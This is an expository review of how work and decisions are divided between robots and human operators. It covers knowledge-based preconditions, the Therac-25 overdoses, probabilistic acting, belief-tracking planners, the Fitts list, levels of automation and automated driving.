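Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, starts from an agent's local state, which is all the information the agent can use when it chooses its next action. For a robot, this might be its current sensor readings and the contents of its memory. An agent cannot tell two situations apart if its local state is the same in both. It knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation that it cannot tell apart from the present one. With *K*ᵢ*φ* standing for "agent *i* knows *φ*", the definition is:

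*K*ᵢ*φ* is true in situation *s* if and only if *φ* is true in every possible situation *s′* that *i* cannot distinguish from *s*.

Knowledge in this sense is always true, because the present situation is one of those the agent cannot rule out. The agent does not need a mind. Moses applies the definition to the switch of a bedside lamp. In the "off" position, the switch knows that the lamp is dark. If the bulb can burn out, however, the switch does not know in the "on" position that the lamp is shining. What a machine knows therefore depends on which faults its designer counts as possible.

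A robot may have enough information to answer a question even if its program never works out the answer. Moses therefore says the designer must get the necessary information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has that information.

### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

Suppose a bank requires its cash machines to pay out only to customers who have enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and turns her down. Nothing in the rule refers to what the machine knows, but the machine cannot tell Alice from a customer with an empty account, so if it paid her, it would also pay that customer and break the rule.

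Moses generalises this as the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If *φ* is a necessary condition for agent *i* to do *α*, then *K*ᵢ*φ* is a necessary condition too. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that *i* does *α* in some situation *s* without knowing *φ*.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible situation *s′* that *i* cannot tell apart from *s* and in which *φ* is false.
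3. Agent *i* has the same local state in both situations, so it does *α* in *s′* as well.
4. It then does *α* while *φ* is false, so *φ* was not a necessary condition after all.

Step 3 assumes that the local state alone determines whether the agent acts. Moses calls such an action "conscious", though it need not involve awareness. The assumption fails for an arm that jerks because of a short circuit, or for a program that chooses at random. It holds for a trained neural network that always gives the same output for the same input. If a safe road and a dangerous one produce the same input, training cannot make the network overtake only on the safe one.

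The principle covers world knowledge, such as whether the road is clear. An agent also needs task knowledge, and an older line of research uses the term "knowledge preconditions" mainly for this second kind. *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* says that an agent can perform an action only if it has a recipe for it and can identify the things the action involves. For example, a robot may know that it is safe to close valve 12 but not know which valve that is.

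### Who can know each condition

To divide decisions by this principle, designers ask whether the robot, the operator, both or neither can know each condition of a sub-task. A party that can know all the conditions can decide alone. If the conditions are split between the two, one must inform the other before either may act. If neither can know some condition, nobody may act until the designers add a source of information or change the task.

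The table below applies this rule to overtaking and adds a remote operator. Only the conditions come from the paper by Barbera and colleagues. The table is for a vehicle with working cameras, radar and wheel sensors, and an operator who sees the video and receives traffic reports.

| Condition | Can the vehicle know it? | Can the operator know it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is not too slippery | Yes, from its wheel sensors | No, ice may not show on video | The vehicle must inform the operator if she is to decide |
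| The next oncoming vehicle is far enough away | Yes, by radar | Only roughly | The vehicle should judge this |
| There are no roadworks in the passing zone | Not if they are new and out of camera range | Yes, from traffic reports | The operator must inform the vehicle if it is to decide |
| No emergency vehicle is approaching with its siren on | Yes | Yes, if the link carries sound | Either can check |
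| The delivery van in front is not about to stop | Not for certain | Not for certain, though she may guess better | Strictly, nobody may overtake |
| No vehicle is hidden behind the next hilltop | No | No | Nobody may overtake |

The NIST list contains a slightly different version of the last condition, "no hill blocks the view". A hill matters to an overtaking driver only because the driver cannot know what is behind it, so this is a condition on the driver's knowledge. If a roadside camera showed the far side of the hill, the designers could drop this condition.

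When conditions are split between the parties, they do not have to exchange every fact. Moses describes four agents in a row who each hold a number, and the first must print the largest. Each agent passes along the larger of its own number and the one it has received. The first agent knows the maximum after receiving one message, although it has seen only two of the four numbers, because it can rely on the others to follow this rule. Similarly, an operator could press one button to signal that all her conditions for overtaking hold. But if operators sometimes press it out of habit, the vehicle can no longer infer anything about the road from the signal.

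Delay also causes a problem, because a message describes the situation at the time it was sent. Moses calls a fact stable if it stays true once it becomes true. "The operator has checked the traffic report" is stable, so the vehicle can still rely on it two seconds later. "No cyclist is swerving" could become false in that time, so the vehicle would have to check this itself just before pulling out, however well the operator can see the cyclist.

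### When both parties have to act

The principle has stronger consequences when the actions of the robot and the operator depend on each other. Suppose a robot may grip a cable only after someone has cut the power, and the operator may release the cable's clamp only after the robot has gripped it. The operator must then know that the robot knew the power was off. In symbols, this is *K*ₕ*K*ᵣ*φ*, where *h* is the human, *r* is the robot and *φ* is "someone has cut the power". She can infer this from a confirmed grip, without a separate message about the power, provided that she can rely on the robot to follow its rule.

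Actions that must happen at exactly the same time require common knowledge. Each party must know the relevant fact, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Moses points out that this may be hard or even impossible to achieve, depending on how the parties communicate. Over a radio link that can lose messages, whoever sends the last message cannot be sure that it arrived. A designer can avoid this problem by ordering the actions, so that the robot holds a load still while the operator moves something else.

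### What a supervisor has to know

A supervisor may do nothing for long periods, so a list of conditions for her own actions does not cover everything she needs to know. Moses and Shamo (2013) therefore ask, in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, what she must know to notice when a system is behaving unacceptably.

The definition of knowledge given above is too generous for people, because it credits them with every logical consequence of what they see. By that standard, a chess player would know the result of a game after the first move. Moses and Shamo instead build up the operator's knowledge in three layers:

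- **Explicit knowledge** is what the display shows. For example, a pilot sees that the landing gear is up and the wing flaps are not fully extended.
- **Automatic knowledge** is what a trained person grasps at once from the display. The pilot sees that the aircraft is not ready to land.
- **Deduced knowledge** comes from a fixed set of rules that the person has learned. One of the pilot's rules is that an aircraft on its final approach must have the gear down and the flaps out, so she concludes that she has to climb away and try again.

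The operator applies her rules only once and cannot use one rule's conclusion in another. This crudely represents how little reasoning a person can do in a hurry. Moses and Shamo write *K̂*ₕ*φ* when the operator "knows" *φ* in this limited sense. Unlike knowledge in the strict sense, what she "knows" in this way can be false, for instance because an indicator is broken.

They then set two requirements. The operator's knowledge is **sound** if everything she reads off the display or grasps automatically is true and all her rules are correct. It is **adequate** if she also recognises every unacceptable state of the system. With *p*_bad standing for "the present state is unacceptable", adequacy requires

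*p*_bad ⇒ *K̂*ₕ *p*_bad.

Adequacy includes soundness, because otherwise an alarm that never stopped ringing would count as adequate. Moses and Shamo give the example of a designer who saves money by fitting a single "wheels up" light. When the light is off, the wheels may be locked down or still moving, so the pilot cannot tell whether it is safe to land.

Theorem 1 connects the two kinds of knowledge. If the operator's knowledge is sound, then

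*K̂*ₕ*φ* ⇒ *K*ₕ*φ*.

In words, anything she concludes with her limited reasoning is something she also knows in the strict sense. This is because her conclusions depend only on her local state, so she would reach the same ones in every situation she cannot tell apart from the present one. Soundness makes them true in all of those situations, which is the definition of strict knowledge. Corollary 2 turns the theorem around:

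¬*K*ₕ*φ* ⇒ ¬*K̂*ₕ*φ*.

If a fact could be either true or false given the operator's local state, she cannot use sound rules to work out which it is. A designer can therefore find some failures of supervision by looking for a good situation and a bad one in which the operator has the same information, without needing a theory of how people think.

### The Therac-25

Moses and Shamo apply this to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with X-rays or electrons. It massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe two of these accidents, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas.

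On 21 March 1986, the operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed that the prescription was for electrons, and moved the cursor up to correct it. The screen indicated that the data had been verified and the beam was ready, so she started the treatment. But part of the software had not registered her correction, which could leave the turntable set for one kind of treatment and other settings for another. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months afterwards. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who also received a fatal overdose.

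Moses and Shamo simplify the fault and assume that the machine treats the patient according to the original data. They compare two histories:

| | Missed correction | Processed correction |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator does | Enters data, corrects it, starts treatment | Enters data, corrects it, starts treatment |
| What the machine processes | The original data only | The original data, then the correction |
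| What the screen shows at the start | Corrected data, machine ready | Corrected data, machine ready |
| Treatment | Wrong | Right |

In this model, *p*_bad means that the machine is treating the patient but has not processed the corrected data. *p*_bad is true in the first history and false in the second. Since the operator has the same local state in both, she does not know *p*_bad in the strict sense, and by Corollary 2 no sound rule can reveal it to her. She could learn in training to assume that the machine had missed every correction, but she would then be wrong whenever it had processed one.

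The fix is to show a "data ready" signal only after the machine has processed the latest data. Until then, the indicator could show red and the machine could refuse to start. The operator can then tell the two histories apart before she begins treatment. Moses and Shamo do not recommend adding a light for every fact an operator needs, and they leave the design of a good display to others.

The timing of the signal matters more than their definition of adequacy suggests. That definition requires the operator to recognise the bad state once it exists, which would have been too late in Tyler because the overdose took less than a second. The Knowledge of Preconditions principle is more useful here. Processing the correction is a necessary condition for starting treatment, so whoever starts treatment must already know that the machine has processed the correction.

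The conclusion that no training could have helped also depends on what the model includes in the operator's memory. Her local state contains the status of the data and of the machine, but not how fast she typed. The hospital's physicist worked with her to reproduce the fault and found that it appeared when someone edited the prescription quickly. An operator who knew this could have avoided the overdose by editing slowly. But nobody at the hospital knew it before the second accident, and the interface encouraged speed. According to the sidebar *The Operator Interface*, operators had complained that data entry took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy values by pressing the return key.

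Moses and Shamo also end their model when treatment starts, so it omits the misleading information that followed. The machine stopped, showed the message "Malfunction 54", which the operator could not interpret, and classified the problem as a low-priority pause. It displayed a dose of 6 units, although she had asked for 202. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she could not see or hear the patient. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient felt a second shock. The false dose reading is a failure of soundness and may well have been worse than no reading.

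Another way to repair the machine does not rely on the operator. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error only blew fuses. US regulators later told the manufacturer that a hardware interlock on the Therac-25's turntable appeared necessary, according to a letter reprinted in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. An interlock can detect the turntable's position directly, so it can block a treatment when the operator lacks the information to do so. But it offers less protection if it depends on the software it is supposed to check. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's retrospective written 30 years later, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use.

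### Acting without certainty

The "data ready" signal gives the operator knowledge only because Moses and Shamo assume that the machine works correctly. They discuss the same problem with a car's warning light for low brake fluid. If the light can fail, a driver who sees that it is off cannot rule out low fluid, so she does not know that she has enough. Almost any sensor can fail, so a designer who applied the strict definition would have to forbid almost every action.

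Some planning programs have used this strict requirement to keep planning simple. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013) requires the agent to know that all of an action's preconditions hold, and assumes that the agent's observations are never wrong. *Probabilistic Agent Programs* relaxes this requirement, so that an agent may act when the precondition is true with at least a chosen probability *p*.

Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, work out what such a relaxation demands of an agent's beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob should act together, but each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages. Bob acts if he receives at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. He also replies "yes" or "no" to say whether he will act, and Alice acts whatever she hears. She may be in any of three positions:

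| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob will act |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

Her average belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is exactly the probability that Bob acts with her. Zamir and Moses prove that this holds generally. If *β*(*φ*) is the agent's degree of belief in *φ*, then

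average of *β*(*φ*) when the agent does *α* = probability that *φ* holds when the agent does *α*.

A robot that has to be right 99% of the time must therefore be 99% sure on average when it acts, though it can be less sure on some occasions. Alice meets a 95% requirement even though she occasionally acts when she is certain that Bob will not. If she did not act after a "no", the success rate would rise from 99% to about 99.9%.

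An agent can even meet a required success rate when its belief is nearly always slightly below that rate. If the required rate is 95%, it could act with a belief of about 0.9495 in 99% of cases and with certainty in the other 1%, which averages 0.95. But its belief can't be far below the required rate very often. Zamir and Moses show that if the success rate is at least 1 − *ε*², the agent's belief is at least 1 − *ε* in at least a share 1 − *ε* of the cases where it acts. For example, if overtaking must be safe 99.99% of the time, *ε* is 0.01, and the vehicle must be at least 99% sure in at least 99% of its attempts.

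These results assume that the action and the condition are independent given what the agent knows. This holds if the agent's information fully determines whether it acts, or if the condition concerns the past or present, such as whether the lane is empty now. "Belief" here means the correct probability given the agent's information. A robot that reports 99% confidence may be right much less often, in which case the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

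A long list of conditions is also harder to satisfy when each condition is only probable. If the vehicle and the operator are each 99% sure of their half of the conditions and their errors are independent, the chance that both halves hold is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. With 35 independent conditions and 99.9% confidence in each, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999³⁵, or about 96.6%. The real conditions for overtaking are not independent, since fog affects many of them at once, so a designer can't simply multiply the figures. But being fairly sure of every condition on a long list can still leave a substantial risk that at least one doesn't hold.

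### Robots that track what a person believes

If the parties have to inform each other, the robot needs a way to decide what to tell the operator. It could report everything, but she has limited attention. An alternative is to give the robot a model of what she already believes.

*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) does this with the same idea of indistinguishable situations. A robot and a human sort coloured cubes from two tables into two boxes. Each table's cubes must all go in one box, separate from the other table's. While the human walks to the other table to fetch a white cube, the robot puts a red one in the first box. The planner keeps a list of everything the robot might have done from her point of view. It could have left the red cube on the table, kept hold of it, or put it in either box.

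When the operator returns, she sees that the cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, and the planner rules out those two possibilities. If the boxes are transparent, she can also see which one holds the cube. If they are opaque, it could be in either box. The planner assumes that she will act only if her next action is possible in every situation she has not ruled out. With opaque boxes, she cannot put down the white cube yet, because she does not know which box is free. The robot can tell her that the second box is empty, or wait for her to ask.

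With three cubes, the robot can avoid having to talk to the human. It puts the red cube in the first box while she is away, but holds on to a yellow cube from the same table until she returns. When she sees it put the yellow cube in the first box, she can work out that the red one is there too. An earlier planner by the same group would have had the robot speak as soon as she came back.

Keeping track of all the possibilities takes a lot of computing. If the robot has *m* choices at each step and can take up to *K* steps while the human is away, the number of cases grows roughly as *m*^*K*. Shekhar and colleagues report the following planning times for opaque boxes:

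| Cubes | Robot's steps while the human is away | Situations considered at once, at most | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 2 | 4 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | up to 2 | 7 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | up to 4 | 14 | 3.5 hours |

The robot does this planning in advance, and a better implementation than the current Python prototype might be much faster. But the growth comes from the number of possible histories, and a remote operator who looks after several robots may miss far more than four steps. Shekhar and colleagues recommend the method for short face-to-face interactions. They had not yet finished testing this version of the planner with users.

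Other systems estimate the person's state of mind without listing every possibility. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) have a robot use its own observations to estimate what a teammate believes about a household. They tested this in simulation, extended it to a real robot, and used the estimates to decide how to help the teammate. They describe the result as level 1 situation awareness, so it covers what the teammate has perceived but not how she interprets it.

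A person's goals can be as hard to see as her beliefs. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a human and a robot build something together but see the target from different sides, and the robot does not know the human's view. A language model predicts what the human would do under each candidate goal and compares this with what she has done. The robot's planner and conversation software then use the resulting probabilities. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes similar probabilistic planners that infer how much a person trusts the robot, or infer her intended order of assembly from the parts and tools she picks up.

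A robot can also choose its actions to make its goal easier to recognise. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), this requires a model of how an observer interprets what the robot does. The robot holds this model itself and needs no further input from the observer while it works. The observer therefore doesn't have to answer questions, but the robot may not find out if its model is wrong.

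These planners all depend on evidence about what the person has noticed. In the cube task, Shekhar and colleagues count an action as shared only if the human and the robot are at the same table and both attending to it. A robot in a reactor building cannot see whether its operator is looking at the screen. The robot knows only that it sent a warning, unless the control room tracks her gaze or the robot asks her to confirm the warning.

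## Giving each function to the party better suited to it

When the robot and the operator could both obtain the facts for a decision, access to those facts doesn't settle which of them should decide. An obvious answer is to give each function to whichever of them performs it better. For example, a motor can press with the same force all day and a person can't, while a person can often tell at a glance that something in a scene is wrong.

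Designers also need some criterion, because without one they tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. Cummings (2014) writes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that most engineers have little or no training in how people interact with complex systems, and that many control engineers see the human as a disturbance that good design should remove. Comparing abilities at least makes designers consider what the operator does well.

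### The Fitts list

In 1951 a group of American psychologists, with Paul Fitts as editor, published a report on the future of air traffic control. It contained eleven statements about what people and the machines of the time did better:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
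| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from examples to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and that cost, training, maintenance and the need to keep up skills might also matter. A designer who applied the Fitts list literally would overlook these warnings, automating the functions in the right-hand column and leaving the others to people.

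*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) is the best-known defence of the Fitts list. More elaborate methods include many more variables, but most apply only to narrow cases, and researchers have often tested them only in laboratories. The Fitts list is simple, covers mental and physical work, and captures what de Winter and Dodou consider the main regularity of automation, which is that engineers automate a function when a machine does it better. Even Nehemiah Jordan, one of the list's strongest critics, agreed in 1963 that the individual facts in it were correct.

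But de Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains decisions engineers have already made, rather than as a guide to new ones. A theory could perfectly predict what engineers automate even if half of their decisions were mistakes. A designer needs evidence that following the list leads to better results.

### A test with a robot arm

Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, looked for such evidence in a task that resembles polishing a damaged aircraft part. A robot arm with handlebars held a tool over a flat screen, which showed the damage as black rectangles. To remove the damage, someone had to hold the tool over it and press down. Between 5 and 40 newtons, pressing harder removed the damage faster, but pressing on an undamaged spot created new damage.

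The team split the task into positioning the tool and applying force. Either function could go to the person or the robot, which gave four possible arrangements. The 26 participants completed five trials in each arrangement. The Fitts list suggests that the person should position the tool, because this requires perception and judgement, and that the robot should supply the steady force.

That arrangement clearly worked better than the reverse. When participants steered and the robot pressed, they caused less new damage than when the robot steered and they pressed, and took about as long. They also found the work less frustrating and less physically demanding, and felt more useful. They preferred this division to doing everything by hand, although it was neither faster nor more accurate.

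The robot was fastest when it did both jobs and the participant only watched for errors. If speed is the only criterion, the list should give both functions to the robot. However, the robot followed a path that the team had programmed around the damage, so it did not need the perception that was supposed to favour the human. The team had also tuned it to work near the limits of what a person can physically do, and made it err at fixed points so that the supervisor had something to correct. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether to share this task, although it does support one way of sharing it over another.

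Participants felt least autonomous, useful and engaged as supervisors, yet they rated this arrangement second for overall acceptance. Mol and colleagues suggest that participants valued the lighter work, and that acceptance might fall if they supervised for a long time.

### Levels and stages of automation

A designer does not have to give a whole decision to one party. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of levels of automation, from the human deciding everything to the machine deciding everything. It has ten steps:

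| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the human |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if it decides to |
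| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a lot for a robot on a weak radio link. At level 5, the robot waits for the operator's approval, so a lost message stops the work. At level 6, it acts unless she objects in time, so if a message is lost, it acts on a decision nobody has checked.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, apply the scale separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Suppose an inspection robot in a nuclear plant has to stop a leak by closing a valve. One possible design would be:

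| Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The robot films the pipes and records sounds on its own, then sends the recordings to the operator | 7 |
| Analysing it | The robot marks three likely places for the leak, and the operator works out which is leaking | 3 |
| Deciding | The robot suggests a valve, and the operator chooses that one or another | 4 |
| Acting | The robot closes the chosen valve without further commands and reports back | 7 |

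These scores are rough because Sheridan and Verplank wrote the levels for decisions, and the levels fit the earlier stages only loosely. But a single score for the whole sub-task would not show that the operator makes the diagnosis. If the plant bought a better leak detector, the designers could raise the level of automation for the analysis and still let the operator choose the valve.

Designers who use this model consider more than comparative ability when they choose the levels. They first consider the effects on the operator, including her workload, her situation awareness, and whether she becomes complacent or loses skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

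An experiment with pilots gives some support for setting the stages separately. According to *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked more accurately with automation than without it. But they responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer located and identified the target and they released the weapon themselves than when the computer did everything.

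Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical. In a debate about levels of automation, they report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance during twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took his levels. Cummings defends the levels more modestly, saying that they helped engineers picture their options and gave them a language for discussing those options.

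More recent work tries to calculate which level is safe. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, treat a level as the set of actions that the automation can take. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems.) Their method has three main steps:

1. A psychological model simulates a driver, and a learning program condenses the simulated behaviour into a simpler model of what the car can know about the driver.
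2. Another program treats driving as a game between the car and the driver, and searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does.
3. If it finds no such strategy, the designers refine the model of the driver or change the actions available to the car.

For example, if a car can detect an inattentive driver early, a slight alert may be enough, with emergency braking as a backup. The right level depends on both how well the automation drives and what it can detect about the driver. The guarantee covers only behaviour in the simplified model, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried the method on one simplified driving scenario.

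### Dividing decisions by the kind of reasoning

Another way to refine the comparison is to consider what kind of reasoning a decision needs. In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour happens without conscious attention, like keeping a car in its lane. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure, such as the steps in a manual for a particular warning light. Knowledge-based behaviour is for unfamiliar situations, in which a person has a goal but no ready rule and must work out a plan. ("Knowledge" has a narrower meaning here than in task analysis, since a skill or a rule also depends on facts about the situation.)

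Cummings adds expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge under very different conditions. For example, a pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any. She also adds uncertainty, which usually increases from skills to expertise. From these she derives a degree of automation for each kind of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Example from flying | Degree of automation |
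|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Holding course, altitude and speed | Best candidate, if sensors reliably report the aircraft's state and any error |
| Rule-based | Following the procedure for an engine warning | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge-based | Deciding where to land without engine power | Partial, to help organise, filter and combine data |
| Expertise | Quickly judging a rare failure after experience of many others | Human reasoning is better, with automation as a teammate |

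Holding an aircraft steady is skill-based because the pilot keeps comparing its actual state with the intended one and correcting the difference. An autopilot does the same using gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite navigation. It measures the difference more precisely and corrects it sooner than a person, who reacts about half a second late and finds it hard to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

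A skill is a poor candidate for automation if the sensors are inadequate. Cummings points out that even the most advanced surgical robots of 2014 were remote-controlled, because their tools lacked sensors reliable enough for the robots to detect and correct errors by themselves.

A single flight can require several kinds of behaviour at once. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost power in both engines in 2009, the captain made the knowledge-based decision to land on the Hudson River, while the onboard computers trimmed the aircraft and calculated the best gliding speed. That same year, ice caused the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 to give false readings. Cummings attributes the crash to the pilots' lack of the knowledge or expertise needed to cope with this uncertainty.

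Planning a route is mostly rule-based. Given a start, a destination and rules about traffic, a program can find the quickest path much faster than a person. But it uses only the variables its designers chose, which may not include an accident or a storm on the way. The criteria for the best route can also change during the journey, and under time pressure a good route now may be better than an ideal one later. Cummings therefore recommends that the human and the computer plan together. In a search task she cites, one operator controlled several robots, and letting the operator coach the automated system improved results by up to 50%.

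The program does badly on the road partly because it lacks information. If it receives live traffic reports, it can avoid the accident without reasoning any better. An operator may likewise do better at a rule-based task because of the reports she can read, so the type of reasoning alone does not show who should plan the route.

### Splitting a decision into parts

A single decision often has some parts that engineers can write down as rules and some that they cannot. Kaliardos and Hansman, in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, call a process structured if it can be reduced to well-defined rules, meaning that it could be an ordinary computer program. An unstructured process cannot be reduced this way, and a semi-structured process has both structured and unstructured parts. The paper is related to Kaliardos's 1999 doctoral thesis of the same title.

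A pilot considers the weather, the airline's needs and instructions from air traffic control, then gives the autopilot a target such as an altitude. The autopilot reaches the target by fixed rules, but nobody can fully write down how the pilot combines these considerations. The decision to overtake a car divides in a similar way. A program can compare the distance to the next oncoming vehicle with the length of the passing zone, but it is hard to write a rule for judging whether oncoming vehicles are behaving normally.

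Structured parts of a decision suggest automation and unstructured parts suggest a person, but Kaliardos and Hansman leave the choice to the designer because people can also handle structured parts and automation can handle unstructured ones. For example, pilots follow structured, written procedures in emergencies, which help even novices make good decisions quickly. A neural network is automated, but its designers may not be able to say which rules it follows.

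They also give reasons not to force a decision into rules. The designers may not understand the problem well enough, the necessary inputs may be unavailable, or the decision may call for moral judgement. Fixed rules also contain assumptions about where the robot will work. If those assumptions are wrong, the robot may follow its program perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

### What automated driving leaves to the driver

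Automating skills first, as Cummings recommends, changes the human's share of the work. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) tried to count what remains for a newly qualified driver at each of the six levels of driving automation defined by the standards body SAE International.

They took 128 skills from a European working group on driving tests and 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. No list of knowledge-based behaviours existed, so they collected 65 from descriptions of advanced driving courses. They then used the SAE definitions, the few relevant studies and the features of existing driver-assistance systems to estimate how many the driver would still need at each level. Ranges reflect differences between systems or driving conditions:

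| SAE level | What the system does | Skills | Rules | Knowledge-based behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves the driving to the human | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | 127–114 | 255–250 | 65–81 |
| 2 | Does both while the driver watches the road | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions, but may ask the driver to take over | 114–43 | 250–66 | 81–34 |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and does not rely on the driver | 40–0 | 51–29 | 0 or unknown |
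| 5 | Drives in all conditions | 39–0 | 29–0 | 0 |

The figures for levels 4 and 5 are largely guesses, and the knowledge figure for level 3 is a rough estimate.

Assistance systems at levels 1 and 2 reduce the number of skills the driver needs but may add 16 knowledge-based behaviours. For example, she has to understand which tasks the system is handling and when she can safely do something else. At level 3, she may normally need only 43 of the 128 skills, but must still be able to drive manually when the system requests help. Skills she has not used for a long time may have faded by then, so she may have to work out a familiar manoeuvre as if it were new. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that relying on the driver as a fallback at this level appears misplaced.

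The counts are less exact than they look, because they give checking the oil the same weight as an emergency stop. Nobody has tested the framework on real drivers. The list of knowledge-based behaviours includes things that a course can teach, such as how to approach a curve, and a driver with enough practice would handle these as skills. The list also leaves out many truly unfamiliar situations because nobody has thought of them.

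Heikoop and colleagues suggest first automating the tasks that people do badly, such as parallel parking, and the easier ones later. This would follow the Fitts principle more closely than current systems do, since they often help with braking and steering that most drivers already do well. They add that tasks that are hard for drivers also tend to be hard to program. Parking is an exception, since some cars could already park themselves in 2014.

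### Replacing a function or changing the job

The level 3 driver illustrates a deeper objection to dividing work by ability. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that such methods treat a machine as a substitute for one piece of human work, as if the rest of the job stayed the same. "MABA-MABA" is a nickname for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In their view, automation transforms how people work and makes them adapt their skills and routines. When a robot takes over the drilling, for example, its operator has to learn to spot a misaligned drill in a camera image, a skill that drilling by hand didn't require.

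Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and automation work well together, which leads towards designing for interdependence. De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of this kind offer useful insights but are hard to prove wrong and don't help designers decide whether to automate a particular function. They also point out that the 1951 report anticipated much of the criticism. The report expressed doubt that people could successfully monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and it predicted that pilots who relied too much on an autopilot would lose some of their manual skill.

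Those warnings are in the report but not in the list, so a designer who uses only the list will miss them. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Parasuraman and colleagues also accept that automation changes human activity. Designers who use their model must consider those changes, but only the ones they can foresee.

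*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the comparison itself, arguing that human engineering has from the beginning tried to make people perform more reliably, like machines. But the Fitts list includes improvisation and judgement among people's strengths, and de Winter and Dodou say nobody can describe these abilities in mechanical terms. The criticism applies better to designers who value only speed and consistency, since machines are nearly always faster and more consistent than people.

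If the robot gets everything it does better, the operator gets the remaining tasks, whether or not they make a sensible job. She may spend hours watching and then suddenly face the hardest problem of the day, with less awareness of the situation than if she had been doing the work. The list also ignores functions that neither party does well. For instance, if neither the robot nor the operator can know whether a car is hidden behind a hill, the operator's better judgement is no reason to let her approve overtaking.

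### The comparison in 2026

The Fitts list compared people with the machines of 1951, and some of its entries are now wrong. It lists storing large amounts of information as a human strength. The later version that Cummings reprints gives machines the advantage in literal recall and people the advantage in remembering principles and strategies. By 2011, according to de Winter and Dodou, computers could also beat people at recognising faces and reading lips in some circumstances. Designers can update the list, but some entries may become false while a robot is still in service.

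The psychologist James Reason raised a more basic objection in 1987, writing that a machine should do any task someone can describe exactly, and that only tasks nobody can describe need a flexible human. The human share would then shrink as engineers learned to describe more tasks. Machine learning has since let machines do some tasks that nobody can describe, because a neural network can learn from examples that nobody has turned into rules.

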